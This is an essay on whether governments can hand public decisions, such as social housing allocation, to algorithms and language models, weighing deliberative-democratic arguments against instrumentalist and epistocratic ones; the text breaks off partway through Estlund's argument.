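# Algorithms in Public Decisions and Democratic Self-Government

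## What is handed to algorithms, and what self-government requires

Public authities use algorithms, procedures that a computer follows to turn data into a result, for a growing share of governing. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it affects who receives a benefit, which complaint an official reads first, or what a council believes its residents want. Democratic self-government is the idea that people bound by collective decisions should have a part in making them, and theorists disagree about how much of that part they can hand to a machine. Deliberative democracy holds that collective decisions are legitimate when they come out of deliberation among free and equal citizens. On that view, even if an algorithm reached exactly the decisions the citizens would have reached, their deliberation would still be missing. Other theorists care more about whether the decisions are good, and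 they see less to lose in handing them to a machine.

Social housing is a useful case because there is rarely enough of it, so any allocation rule leaves people waiting. Cardiff has around 9,600 households on its list and about 1,400 homes to let each year, roughly one for every seven households, according to Nation.Cymru's *Housing allocation changes considered to prioritise those most in need* (2026). In November 2026 the city's cabinet was about to consider moving up families whose overcrowding damages their health, which would move other households down the list.

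### Five stages of one decision

Paris introduced a points system for social housing applicants in 2015. City hall sets the criteria, 25 of them according to a 2017 Ville de Paris leaflet, and a computer applies them to the central file of applicants. Ville de Paris' *Un logement social à Paris* (2021), a later leaflet, describes what happens when a flat falls vacant. City staff select every file whose household size and income fit the flat. Points, awarded for things such as overcrowding and the share of income spent on rent, determine the order of these files. After checks, the top five go to a commission of city councillors, members of associations and ordinary Parisians who sign up week by week. The commission chooses three and ranks them. The landlord's own commission can adjust that ranking before it offers the flat to the first household, then to the second and third if necessary.

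All of this happens at one stage, when officials decide individual cases. Before that, somebody had to find out what residents thought, put housing priorities on the council's agenda and write the points system. Somebody also has to hear from the people who think the result is wrong. An algorithm can be used at each of these stages.

HQN's *All change on allocations* reports that Sheffield recently consulted on its housing priorities and let any resident answer, tenant or not. A council that receives thousands of written answers may want software to summarise them. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, too many for municipal staff to handle themselves (Weinberg 2026, *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*). Weinberg also warns that if 200 people out of 10,000 raise a worry about one immigrant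 neighbourhood, a summary may put it under a heading like "community impact", and the councillors will never learn of it.

Setting the agenda is a separate power from deciding, and Ireland has kept the two visibly apart. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations, proposed a change to the country's abortion law, and voters then decided the matter in a referendum (Peixoto, 2025, *The Algorithmic Hand*). Software that ranks residents' comments by relevance also helps set the agenda. If it favours common keywords, it may rank a comment that connects rents to bus routes so low that no councillor reads it.

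The next step is to draft the rule. A French law of 2018 made it compulsory for many local authorities to score social housing applications on a points grid, but left them to choose many of the criteria. According to *La cotation de la demande de logement social en Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur* (2026), a study by Agam, a planning agency in the south of the country, each grid must include 17 national criteria, may draw on 38 optional ones and can add up to ten of the authority's own. Among the 18 grids that Agam compared, the shortest has 30 criteria and the longest, in Nice, has 52. In La Rochelle, the state, the communes, landlords and associations argued over the points before the elected council approved them, according to the Communauté d'Agglomération de La Rochelle, the city's joint authority with its neighbours. Toronto's council instead ordered a mixture of random draw and credit for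 time spent waiting, according to a City of Toronto report. A language model could draft any of these rules. Software has already shaped some of the French grids even without one, because staff must type the local criteria into the national database by hand, and Agam found that several authorities limited the number of local criteria for that reason.

The last stage is handling complaints. An applicant in Paris who turns down a suitable flat or fails to reply loses priority for twelve months. The applicant can write in to explain, and a commission may lift the penalty. An authority could use AI to sort these letters or draft replies. Residents can also use AI. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports on two social tenants who could not afford lawyers and won their appeal with AI legal software.

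### Applying a rule, advising, choosing

At any of these stages, an algorithm may apply a rule that people have made, produce a recommendation for people who then decide, or make the rule or the decision itself. The democratic stakes differ a good deal among these three roles.

On 10 January 2024 Paris changed the points grid it uses to rate applications for social housing. The city's page *Applying for social housing* tells applicants that their rating has changed "even if your situation is identical", and that they need do nothing. Software rescored every file, but a citizen who objects would be disputing choices that people at city hall made earlier, when they rewrote the grid. Where a machine only applies such a rule, citizens can still argue about the rule, vote against the councillors who adopted it and check whether a score follows from it. Errors at this point come mostly from bad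 data or from family circumstances the drafters did not foresee. They can be serious and affect many people at once, but people can still change the rule.

Algorithms that only advise are harder to classify. In France the points are officially an aid to decision, and Agam calls the commissions "souveraines" (sovereign) in their choices. But a commission that followed the ranking every time would be sovereign in name only, and voters would be holding to account people who had not judged the cases. In Paris the points also act as a filter. The commission sees only five files, so the points alone determine the outcome for the sixth household.

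Before an algorithm can make a choice, someone must decide what it should aim for, and that decision is political. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) reports interviews with 13 policymakers in Los Angeles about a system that would assign homeless people to one of three queues: basic services, short-term help with rent, or permanent housing with support. Its designers built it to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness, within the homes available and a fairness constraint. The constraint can require that racial groups receive housing at equal rates or that they leave homelessness at equal rates, but a policy is very unlikely to achieve both. A Los Angeles committee found that Black clients obtained permanent supportive housing at rates equal to or above those of other groups but returned to homelessness much more often, so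 they were clearly worse off by the second standard though not by the first. A city cannot determine which standard it should choose by collecting more data. The policymakers were open to such a tool if human decision-makers worked alongside it, but they disagreed about its design.

Even the structure of a priority list involves a choice of this kind, and a programmer who picked one because it was easier to code would be deciding who goes without. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves one group fully before the next, with weighted shares, which reserve a portion for each group. Suppose that 20 households have urgent needs, 30 serious and 50 moderate, and that there are 30 homes. Strict ranking houses all 20 urgent households, gives each serious one a one-in-three chance and gives the rest nothing. Reserving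 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the homes for the three groups gives their households chances of 75, 30 and 12 per cent. If the supply falls to 15 homes, strict ranking gives urgent households a 75 per cent chance and everyone else none, while weighted shares halve every household's chance. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the relative gap between sections of the population can grow without limit as resources shrink.

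The line between applying a rule and making one can also shift without anybody choosing it. Los Angeles used to rank people for supportive housing by their score on the VI-SPDAT, a 35-question survey of vulnerability. In effect, the survey became the rule on who came first, although its creators had said repeatedly that they did not design it for matching people to homes. White clients also tended to score higher on it than others. Johnston and colleagues explain that the city's housing authority has since limited the score to a test of eligibility. Some proposals would go further and have AI design the procedure by which people decide. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on AI that devises voting rules.

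### The terms of the dispute

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who are willing to revise their views before they decide together. Members of the Paris commission deliberate when one argues that the second file should rank first because of a child's asthma, and another, who had disagreed, changes their mind. Aggregation combines existing preferences into one result, for example by voting, without trying to change them. Sheffield would be aggregating if it counted how many residents ranked overcrowding above time spent on the list and adopted the majority's order.

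Legitimacy is the property that gives a public decision procedure the right to bind people, including those who disagree. If the Paris procedure is legitimate, the household in sixth place ought to accept that the flat goes to someone else. Peixoto uses the word differently, for something that outsiders must grant, and observes that the Irish assembly's proposals gained political force only when the public ratified them. Whether people do accept a procedure is a question of fact, separate from whether they should.

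Theorists disagree about what makes a procedure legitimate. Instrumentalists think it is the procedure's results, so they would defend the points if they got the worst-housed families out soonest. Proceduralists think it is how the procedure treats the people it binds, so they would want to know whether applicants had a say in the grid and whether it gave each of them the same consideration. Many people hold some of both views, which conflict only when a procedure that treats people well produces worse results than one that does not.

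Accountability means that an identifiable person has a duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. A councillor who voted for a new grid, for example, owes that explanation to residents, who can vote the councillor out.

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's formal position relative to a running system as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, each decision needs a person's approval. In Paris, for example, no household gets a flat from the city's list until a commission has chosen that household. A human on the loop may override the system as it runs, like a housing officer who watches the software send out offers and can stop one. With a human out of the loop, the household with the most points would receive its offer automatically. These terms do not specify how much the person changes the outcome, and the same arrangement can put people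 in the loop for five files and out of it for the sixth.

### Rules, predictions and language models

What an official can tell a rejected applicant depends on the kind of system that produced the result. Rule-based software follows criteria that people wrote down, so an official can list the points, show which facts earned them and say what would have made a difference. An applicant who finds the rule unjust then knows what to argue against. A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot understand its grounds, and this can happen without sophisticated technology. *Barriers at every turn* (London Assembly, 2026) reports that applicants for social housing in London find the bidding process opaque and struggle to learn where they stand on the list. Administrative secrecy alone can make a decision opaque, and publication would remove much of that opacity.

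A predictive model instead finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate something about a new person, such as the risk of long-term homelessness. Its weights come from the data, not from a council vote. An official can truthfully say only that, as a group, people with similar records have tended to fare badly or well. That may be excellent evidence, but it is not a reason to allocate homes according to this risk rather than another. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) criticises researchers in the field for treating a prediction as if it were an allocation, and so skipping the questions of what counts as harm, which risks should come first and for which services. The records can also lack necessary information. Social workers described a database that recorded only one person per family, which made it hard for them to justify giving a family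 a home with several bedrooms.

Some authorities let staff bypass an algorithm's score. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a US county that had used a housing allocation algorithm for over two years. Workers there who thought someone's score was wrong could use an alternative assessment or, in rare cases, request priority outright.

Large language models, which developers train on vast bodies of text to produce more text, can read an applicant's letter, summarise a consultation or draft a policy. On request, they will also write a fluent justification for almost any ranking, but this is just more generated text and need not match the process that produced the ranking. Applicants who receive a well-written justification may therefore not notice that they lack an explanation, which would be clear if they had received only a score.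 Weinberg reports a similar weakness in summaries, which can sound reasonable without reflecting what participants said and tend to smooth over their disagreements.

In practice, authorities mix the three kinds of system. An authority might have a language model extract facts from letters and pass them to rule-based software for scoring. The scoring grid would be public and the arithmetic easy to check, but the model could misread a letter without anyone noticing.

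### How widely governments use them

Almost all richer countries now use AI in government, but fewer use it in policymaking. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries with data, which exclude Germany and the United States, used AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one used it for internal processes, 27 in public services and 13 in policymaking. Generative AI, which includes language models, remains less common than older techniques, but 15 countries used it for reports or summaries to inform decisions, and 13 used it to help draft policy documents. Only eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI.

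Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the US government's inventory, published on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. The total is double the previous year's, but an analyst quoted by FedScoop attributes the rise partly to better reporting and partly to a large increase at one agency, NASA. ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports that in a ten-country survey of 3,335 public servants, sponsored by Google, over 70 per cent said they used AI, but only 18 per cent thought their governments used it effectively.

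Counts like these cannot show whether democracy is losing anything. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, notes that judgements of AI's effect on democracy vary with the conception of democracy behind them. In the housing case, those with different conceptions would disagree about which parts of collective decision-making people must do themselves. A thoroughgoing instrumentalist could give any stage to a machine that performed it better. A deliberative democrat might accept automated scoring but insist that people still debate the points. Someone who shares the philosopher John Danaher's worry about "algocracy", governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, would be less concerned with any single stage than with what remains for citizens to do once many are automated.

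## The view that democracy depends on citizens giving one another reasons

Deliberative democrats ask whether a public decision was good, and also whether its makers gave reasons to the people it binds and whether those people could answer.

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson discuss how Oregon decided which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In the early 1990s the state could not afford them all, so a commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by comparing costs with benefits. Capping a tooth ranked far above removing an appendix, and the list caused an outcry. The commission then presented proposals at community meetings, heard objections and revised the list. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would rule out, they found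 more money. A computer could have produced the first list, and a much better computer might have produced the final one. On the deliberative view, Oregonians would still have lost the chance to reason with one another about what to cover.

### From equal citizens to a duty to give reasons

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who did most to revive the theory, argues in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a legally organised process of discussion. Public opinion forms informally, through conversation, associations and the press, and parliaments turn it into binding law. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen, in a passage from *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that Peter quotes in *Deliberative democracy*, starts from the ideal of a democratic association. Its members justify its terms to one another by public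 argument, and they regard its institutions as legitimate to the extent that they provide a framework for that argument. Gutmann and Thompson add that every decision should stay open to challenge, because even careful people make mistakes.

The argument these theorists share runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens are free and equal, so nobody has a natural right to rule anyone else.
2. Laws and public decisions bind people, by force if necessary, including those who disagree.
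3. To bind an equal without justification is to treat that person as an object to manage.
4. People who reason carefully still disagree about what is just, so one person's certainty that a law is right does not justify it to another.
5. Those who impose a decision therefore owe the people it binds reasons that these people can understand and that anyone seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Philosophers call this requirement public reason.
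6. Decision-makers can be wrong and can overlook people's circumstances, so the people bound must have a real chance to answer, before the decision and afterwards.
7. A decision is therefore legitimate only if it comes out of an exchange of reasons among citizens, or among representatives who answer to them, and remains open to challenge.

An instrumentalist will reject step 3 and say that good results are justification enough. For automation, though, the argument is weakest in the move from step 5 to step 6. Cohen counts an outcome as legitimate if and only if equals could freely agree to it based on reasons. Read on its own, the word "could" would allow software to work out what equals would agree to without their having to meet.

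Gutmann and Thompson give two answers. The first is that it is arrogant to assume we know the right resolution before we have heard from the others it affects. This is a sound objection to human officials, who know little about most people's lives, but it would be weaker against a machine that did know the right resolution. The second is that officials who decide for people without seeking their views disrespect them, even if the policy is correct. Because the second answer does not depend on ignorance, it is the only one that reliably supports step 7 once the machine is good enough.

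The conclusion is less demanding than it may sound. Gutmann and Thompson accept bargaining, executive orders and even secret operations, provided that someone justifies the use of these methods at some point in a deliberative process. They also let citizens rely on experts who explain the basis of their conclusions in terms that citizens can follow, if citizens have some independent ground for trust, such as a good record or other experts who check the work. Software could meet similar conditions. Paris can let a computer add up housing points if councillors defend the grid in public and change it when residents show that it is unfair. (Philosophers dispute whether an explanation that the software itself produces would count as a reason.)

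### What a highly competent machine would leave standing

Deliberative democrats give three grounds for keeping people in the exchange of reasons: it improves decisions, educates participants, and expresses respect for them as equals. Suppose Oregon had had a machine that could instantly produce the list that the best possible deliberation would have reached.

The argument from better decisions would then lose most of its force. People deliberate partly to pool what they know and catch each other's errors, and a machine that did this more reliably would be the better choice on that ground. However, Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem* objects to treating government as an information system, because people form preferences while governing. The machine would have to predict what Oregonians would come to want after a year of meetings. Participants also went beyond the agreed question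 of how to divide a fixed budget. Some objected that only the poor faced rationing, and removing that unfairness meant asking for a larger budget. A machine instructed to rank treatments within the budget would not have raised this objection. But a more capable one could, so these are difficulties for the engineers more than objections of principle.

The argument that participation educates citizens holds up better. John Stuart Mill thought that even occasional public duties taught people to weigh interests other than their own. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, valued juries for educating jurors, although he thought judges were quicker and made fewer legal errors. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* applies this argument to AI, saying that citizens learn to govern by taking responsibility for consequences alongside people whose lives are bound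 up with their own, and that an AI system cannot have that experience for them. In ancient Athens, a few professional administrators could have decided matters much faster than the Council of Five Hundred, whose members were chosen by lot, but then most male citizens would never have spent a year in government.

This argument for leaving decisions to citizens applies however good algorithms become, but it protects less than it first seems to. It requires that citizens decide some things that matter, but not any particular ones, so a city could satisfy it by leaving schools to elected parents while automating the housing list. The evidence for it is also mostly historical, and the history is mixed. The Athenian Assembly, despite its practice at debating, voted for a massacre at Mytilene, though it reversed the order after a second debate the next day.

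Of the reasons for having citizens deliberate, respect is the one least weakened by the prospect of a machine that decides perfectly. Gutmann and Thompson argue that the Oregon commission treated people "as subjects, not merely objects, of decision-making" by consulting them before it decided. If it had published the same list without consulting anyone, it would not have shown them that respect, even if the list were just. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues similarly that if an AI system could identify citizens' judgements, nothing would ensure that they had formed those judgements in informed debate, and they would not have made a collective decision for which they could answer.

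However, whether a process expresses respect depends partly on its results. Gutmann and Thompson themselves compare a deliberative process that usually produces bad decisions to playing on a team that constantly loses, and they doubt that such a process would express much respect. If the machine's list would save many more lives than the citizens' list, a patient left to die for the sake of the meetings could reasonably feel slighted. The argument from respect supports a duty on officials to ask, explain and listen before they make binding decisions, but it does not forbid them to use the machine's analysis as they do so.

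### When deference is blind

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) accepts that voters must defer to representatives but objects to blind deference. People defer blindly when they have no control over those who decide and no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have reached after thinking it through with the relevant information. Lafont calls arrangements that demand blind deference "shortcuts" because they skip the slow work of changing fellow citizens' minds. She finds them in proposals to let majorities simply settle deep disagreements, to leave policy to experts, and to give citizens' assemblies the power to decide.

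The last of these surprised many deliberative democrats, who tend to like citizens' assemblies. An assembly chosen by lot resembles the public, but that is not enough for citizens to trust it, because the public disagrees. Some members will share a given citizen's values and others will oppose them, so unless the assembly is unanimous, the citizen has no more reason to identify with its majority than with its minority. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to critics, Lafont imagines a referendum in which voters with no view of their own copy an assembly's recommendation and raise support for it from 65 to 80 per cent. Opponents then face what looks like an overwhelming verdict, enlarged by people who have never considered the question. She would have citizens use assemblies to challenge governments and improve public debate. This is compatible with the Irish practice of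 putting an assembly's proposal to a referendum, so long as voters examine the proposal for themselves.

In the same reply, Lafont also discusses an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which a citizen has read the philosopher David Estlund and concluded that majority voting is the method most likely to reach correct decisions. Goodin objects that this citizen does not defer blindly. Lafont answers that the citizen has a reason to defer but still defers blindly in the political sense, since a correct decision may go against everything the citizen values. Her answer would be the same if the citizen deferred to a well-tested algorithm instead of the majority.

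She also explains why being told the right answer is not enough. Suppose a citizen learns that the law should permit gene editing of human embryos, and that this verdict is very probably correct. It might be correct because the technique is harmless, or because its benefits outweigh serious risks to some people. Each reason commits the citizen to different views on other questions. Someone who has only the verdict can obey it, but they cannot tell which of their other beliefs to revise, and so cannot make it their own.

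Lafont was not writing about software, but her test applies to deference to machines as well as to people. She allows citizens to be ignorant of technical detail. A Parisian who does not know how the housing software works is not deferring blindly if it applies a grid that was adopted by councillors whom voters can remove, and if she has some reason to think the grid reflects shared aims. Deference to a predictive model would be blind if officials chose its goal without public debate, however good its predictions were.

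A harder case is an assistant that has learned one citizen's values and reliably predicts what that citizen would conclude after reflection. The citizen then has reason to expect to agree with the assistant, so deferring to it is not blind. Lafont can still object, because she thinks democratic control requires more than avoiding blind deference. She also holds that citizens owe a justification to everyone they help to coerce, and an assistant that votes exactly as its owner would have gives the owner's opponents no reasons.

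She proposes institutions, including courts, through which any citizen can demand either proper reasons for a law or a change to it. She needs them because she considers it blind simply to accept majority verdicts, and without a way to contest those verdicts, most elections would fail her test for the losing side. But if a right of challenge can make majority rule acceptable, it should also be able to make some rules that software helped to write acceptable. How well citizens can challenge a rule would then matter more than whether a person or software first drafted it.

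### Where language models may take part

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali ask in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) which uses of language models would serve democracy. They sort the projects they reviewed into four kinds, according to what the model is used to do: summarise what people say, combine opinions into a statement that many will support, represent an individual by predicting that person's judgements, or run a discussion.

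They then assess each use against six values. Three matter regardless of results: equality among citizens, citizens' authority over those who govern, and participation in public life. The other three are useful effects: peaceful compromise between competing interests, changes of mind through contact with opponents, and better decisions from pooled knowledge.

Summaries of public submissions fit this view in principle, since a government that can digest thousands of submissions can respond to more people, but they may be inaccurate. When researchers had language models analyse public comments to a US agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models also tended to miss rare but important points, which is the danger Weinberg warns of. Lazar and Manuali hold software to a higher standard than civil servants, because the biases of many different people partly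 cancel out, while one model's bias can affect every consultation that uses it. Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, and Lazar and Manuali expect that developers can build summarisers good enough for the job.

Lazar and Manuali are more troubled by the use of models to combine opinions. In a project called Generative Social Choice, a model wrote new statements from people's views, and 84 per cent of participants said that the one assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that some generated statements win support by being vague, and that we can learn little about bitter disputes from friendly experiments with low stakes. Their main objection is that the losing side lacks a good reason to accept what the model produced. After a majority vote, the losers can check the count and see why they lost.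 The process by which a model turns many opinions into one statement is opaque and may not be repeatable, and someone with an interest in the result could have manipulated the model with hidden instructions.

Even if its predictions were accurate, a model that represents a citizen would have another fault. Because it takes the citizen's preferences from an initial survey, it removes the occasions on which the citizen might have met an opponent and changed their mind. To Lazar and Manuali, models that run discussions seem mostly harmless but only modestly useful. Democracies have enough people to chair meetings but too few citizens willing to give up their evenings to attend. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that much of the willingness to compromise comes from sitting in the same room.

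Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. Majority voting with constitutional protection for minorities meets this standard. Language models do not yet meet it, and arguably never will, so Lazar and Manuali would keep them well away from formal decisions. They welcome the models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. There a model could translate a debate for someone who struggles with the national language, rewrite an official document in plain prose, or reorder a social media feed so that it polarises people less. These uses do not settle disagreements, so nobody has to accept a model's output as binding.

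The argument is strong against letting models make decisions, but weaker against letting them draft proposals. If a model writes a compromise and citizens then vote on it, the losers can accept the result because of the vote, much as they would if a committee clerk had written the text. The informal sphere may also be less safe than Lazar and Manuali suggest. In Habermas's account, it is where people first notice the problems that parliaments later take up. A company whose model ranked what millions of people read could therefore influence legislation without any role in formal procedures. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between the two spheres and that the models available when they wrote were not yet trustworthy in the recommended roles.

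### The argument from recognition

*Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, by Andrew Sorota, head of research at the Office of Eric Schmidt, makes a more psychological argument about respect. It takes from Francis Fukuyama, and ultimately from Hegel, the idea that people want others to recognise them as free and equal, and that liberal democracy lasts because it meets this need. Only people can give this recognition, so an algorithm cannot respect or disrespect an applicant. Explaining the decision more clearly would not help, since "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". The essay argues that representative government has already accustomed citizens to a "paradigm of deference", in which they vote every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts. AI fits easily into that arrangement and could deepen the resentment that feeds populism.

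Sorota is not against the technology. At a citizens' assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, people did the deliberating while organisers used AI to record and analyse it, so that outsiders could see highlights of discussions that usually take place in private.

The recognition argument explains why an applicant might resent an automated refusal even when it is fair and well explained. It explains less about the causes of political anger. Sorota cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which automated systems helped to falsely accuse more than 20,000 families of fraud, but those families would also have been furious if human clerks had accused them. Every election also imposes decisions on the losers. The automated refusal must therefore be worse because nobody is there to answer the applicant. An authority can partly repair this by giving a named official the duty to hear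 the applicant and the power to change the result.

### Does democracy work this way?

Critics have long complained that deliberative democrats describe politics as if it were a seminar. Lafont herself begins with research by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, who found that most Americans' preferences have very little influence on policy. Gutmann and Thompson concede that probably no amount of deliberation would have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If governments already exchange so few reasons with citizens, automating public decisions would not reduce deliberation by much.

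Some uses of algorithms do not end any exchange of reasons. An authority may, for example, use a computer to score files that a clerk once decided in private. But the clerk's decisions also fell short of the ideal of exchanging reasons, and an ideal can be a useful standard even when governments seldom meet it. Because the US government had given reasons for invading Iraq, its critics could return to them when the claims about weapons of mass destruction proved false. Lafont notes that opponents of women's rights used to cite women's political ignorance, which exclusion had helped to produce, as grounds for excluding them further. Likewise, poor deliberation under present institutions does not show whether citizens would deliberate well or badly under better ones.

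Another complaint is that deliberation favours people who are good at it. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some citizens are more practised at the accepted style of argument and that others listen to them more readily. Cohen, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), acknowledges that his ideal procedure and Habermas's exclude inequalities of power by stipulation. The Oregon meetings plainly had this fault, since the poor citizens whom the rationing would affect most were absent.

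Gutmann and Thompson reply that merely adding up preferences takes the existing distribution of power as given and offers no process for changing people's views of it. Lafont goes further, arguing that deliberation can help the weaker side. A mother can forbid her son a vegan diet without argument, but if she has to answer his reasons, they may persuade her. This works only if she engages with them. Poor Oregonians did get a larger health budget, but they depended on other people to notice the injustice. Translation and plain-language software would help such citizens follow and join a debate, but it would not oblige anyone to listen to them.

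The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that democracy did not need citizens to reason together. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described it as a competition between leaders for the people's votes. Gutmann and Thompson accept that deliberation rarely produces consensus and usually has to end in a vote, as it did in Oregon's legislature. But they object that voting alone gives citizens no way to argue about how the votes are counted or what goes on the ballot. Oregon's commission could have put its list to a referendum, but it saw that public opinion was unformed and that the result would depend on how the question was worded.

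In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that every political consensus excludes someone, and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who fight under shared rules instead of promising them rational agreement. Some theorists think disagreement extends to everything. Lafont replies that people need considerable common ground to disagree about anything in particular. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect agreement in most cases and ask opponents only to narrow their differences where they can. This answers Mouffe's objection to consensus but is a weaker answer to her objection about power, because someone still has to decide which disagreements count as reasonable.

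Mouffe's theory does not support letting a model write the compromise. The political adversaries she describes need to see whom they are fighting and what they have lost, and a statement worded to please everyone would hide both. Schumpeter's theory is more permissive, since it would let an elected mayor leave the housing rules entirely to software, provided that voters could remove the mayor at the next election. A deliberative democrat would reply that voters who have never heard a reason for the rules are poorly placed to judge whether to remove the mayor.

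## The view that decisions should go to whoever or whatever decides best

Instrumentalists judge a procedure by its results, so they start with the people whom bad decisions harm. Suppose a machine's list of treatments would have kept 200 more Oregonians alive each year than the citizens' list, for the same money. It is hard to name any benefit to citizens of making their own list that would have been worth so many deaths.

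In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that political power is power over other people, and that people have a right to it only to the extent that their having it produces the best results, including the protection of others' rights. Most instrumentalists have still been democrats, because democracy has a good record. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, since a government that fears the voters has a motive to feed them. But this defence holds only as long as no alternative has a better record, and that alternative could be an algorithm.

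### What better decisions could be worth

Some of the best evidence that algorithms can decide better than people comes from bail decisions. Judges in New York City had to decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial, and state law told them to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several hundred thousand such cases. In their simulation, following the model could reduce failures to appear by up to 25 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 42 per cent with no increase in failures to appear. Racial disparities in jailing could fall at the same time.

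Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the fact that strict and lenient judges received similar cases, and the model still did better. These gains are simulated, and judges who often overrode the model would lose some of them. But even if the true figure were half as large, a city that relied on judges' unaided judgement would be jailing many people unnecessarily.

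The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues in *Automated Prediction* (2012) that minorities have the most to gain from automation. Officials who rely on discretion and intuition can act on prejudice, sometimes without realising it, and automation leaves them less room to do so. Zarsky also suggests that some of the hostility to automated screening arises because it exposes the majority to scrutiny that officials used to reserve for minorities.

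Whether Zarsky is right depends on the system. The Dutch benefits software helped officials accuse thousands of innocent families, and the survey that ranked homeless people in Los Angeles tended to favour White clients. But software is easier to test than clerks are, because an auditor can give it two files that differ only in the surname and see whether the score changes. Testing a thousand clerks this way would take a thousand trials, and some of the clerks would notice. However, auditors can test the software only if the authority gives them access.

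### Results as a source of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what the people want, and output legitimacy from decisions that solve their problems. Populist leaders appeal almost entirely to input legitimacy, claiming that they speak for the majority and that courts and parliaments have no right to obstruct it. Political scientists have found that populist governments tend to weaken civil liberties and increase corruption. Someone who cares about output legitimacy will therefore judge a government partly by how well it protects fundamental rights, and may see algorithms as a way to hold governments to that standard.

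If a government proposed to expel more asylum seekers, a model could estimate how many of those expelled would face torture in the countries they were returned to, and parliament could publish the estimate before it voted. Supporters could still argue for the policy, but they would find it harder to claim that nobody would be hurt. Parliament would still make the decision, and the estimate of the policy's consequences would help citizens judge whether the government's reasons fit the results.

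The estimate would be only as good as its data. If the model learned from officials' past decisions which countries are safe, it would repeat their mistakes and make them look more authoritative. A careful version of the output argument therefore requires that citizens can understand which questions algorithms handle, that parliament chooses those questions, and that people can challenge the answers. Governments often automate decisions without having parliament choose which ones. Britain's data protection regulator has taken the view that a public body with the legal power to make a decision needs no separate law to automate it.

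Under these conditions, a deliberative democrat could accept most of the argument. They would disagree with a bolder claim that sometimes accompanies it, that algorithms would improve policy by freeing governments from voters' irrational and harmful demands. Acting on that claim would require someone to identify which demands are irrational.

### Brennan's case against equal votes

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, rule by those who know most, though most of the schemes he discusses would only give knowledgeable citizens more power than others. He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, or because it dislikes people like him. The defendant has a right not to go to prison on such a verdict. Brennan thinks an electorate is often like this jury. One vote almost never changes the result,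 so voters have little reason to inform themselves, and surveys show that many do not know basic political facts. Yet other people can be sent to war or lose their jobs because of how they vote. He concludes that citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith.

A common objection to a knowledge test for voters is that it would give more power to groups that already have plenty, because well-informed voters are on average richer and more likely to be men. Brennan proposes enlightened preference voting in response. Everyone votes, takes a short quiz on political facts and gives details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same demographic make-up would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and that estimate determines the outcome.

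This is already a proposal for government by algorithm, although Brennan developed it as a reform of elections. It avoids giving the rich extra votes, but the losers could no longer check the result by counting ballots. Someone also has to write the quiz and choose which personal details to include, and different choices could lead to different governments. Brennan accepts that people would abuse an epistocracy, but replies that they abuse democracy too and that the fair comparison is between realistic versions of both. That standard is reasonable and should apply to government by machine as well.

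### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, another American philosopher, gives the best-known answer to arguments of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He reconstructs the case for expert rule, which goes back to Plato, in three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on who made them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions these are.
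3. Those people should therefore rule.

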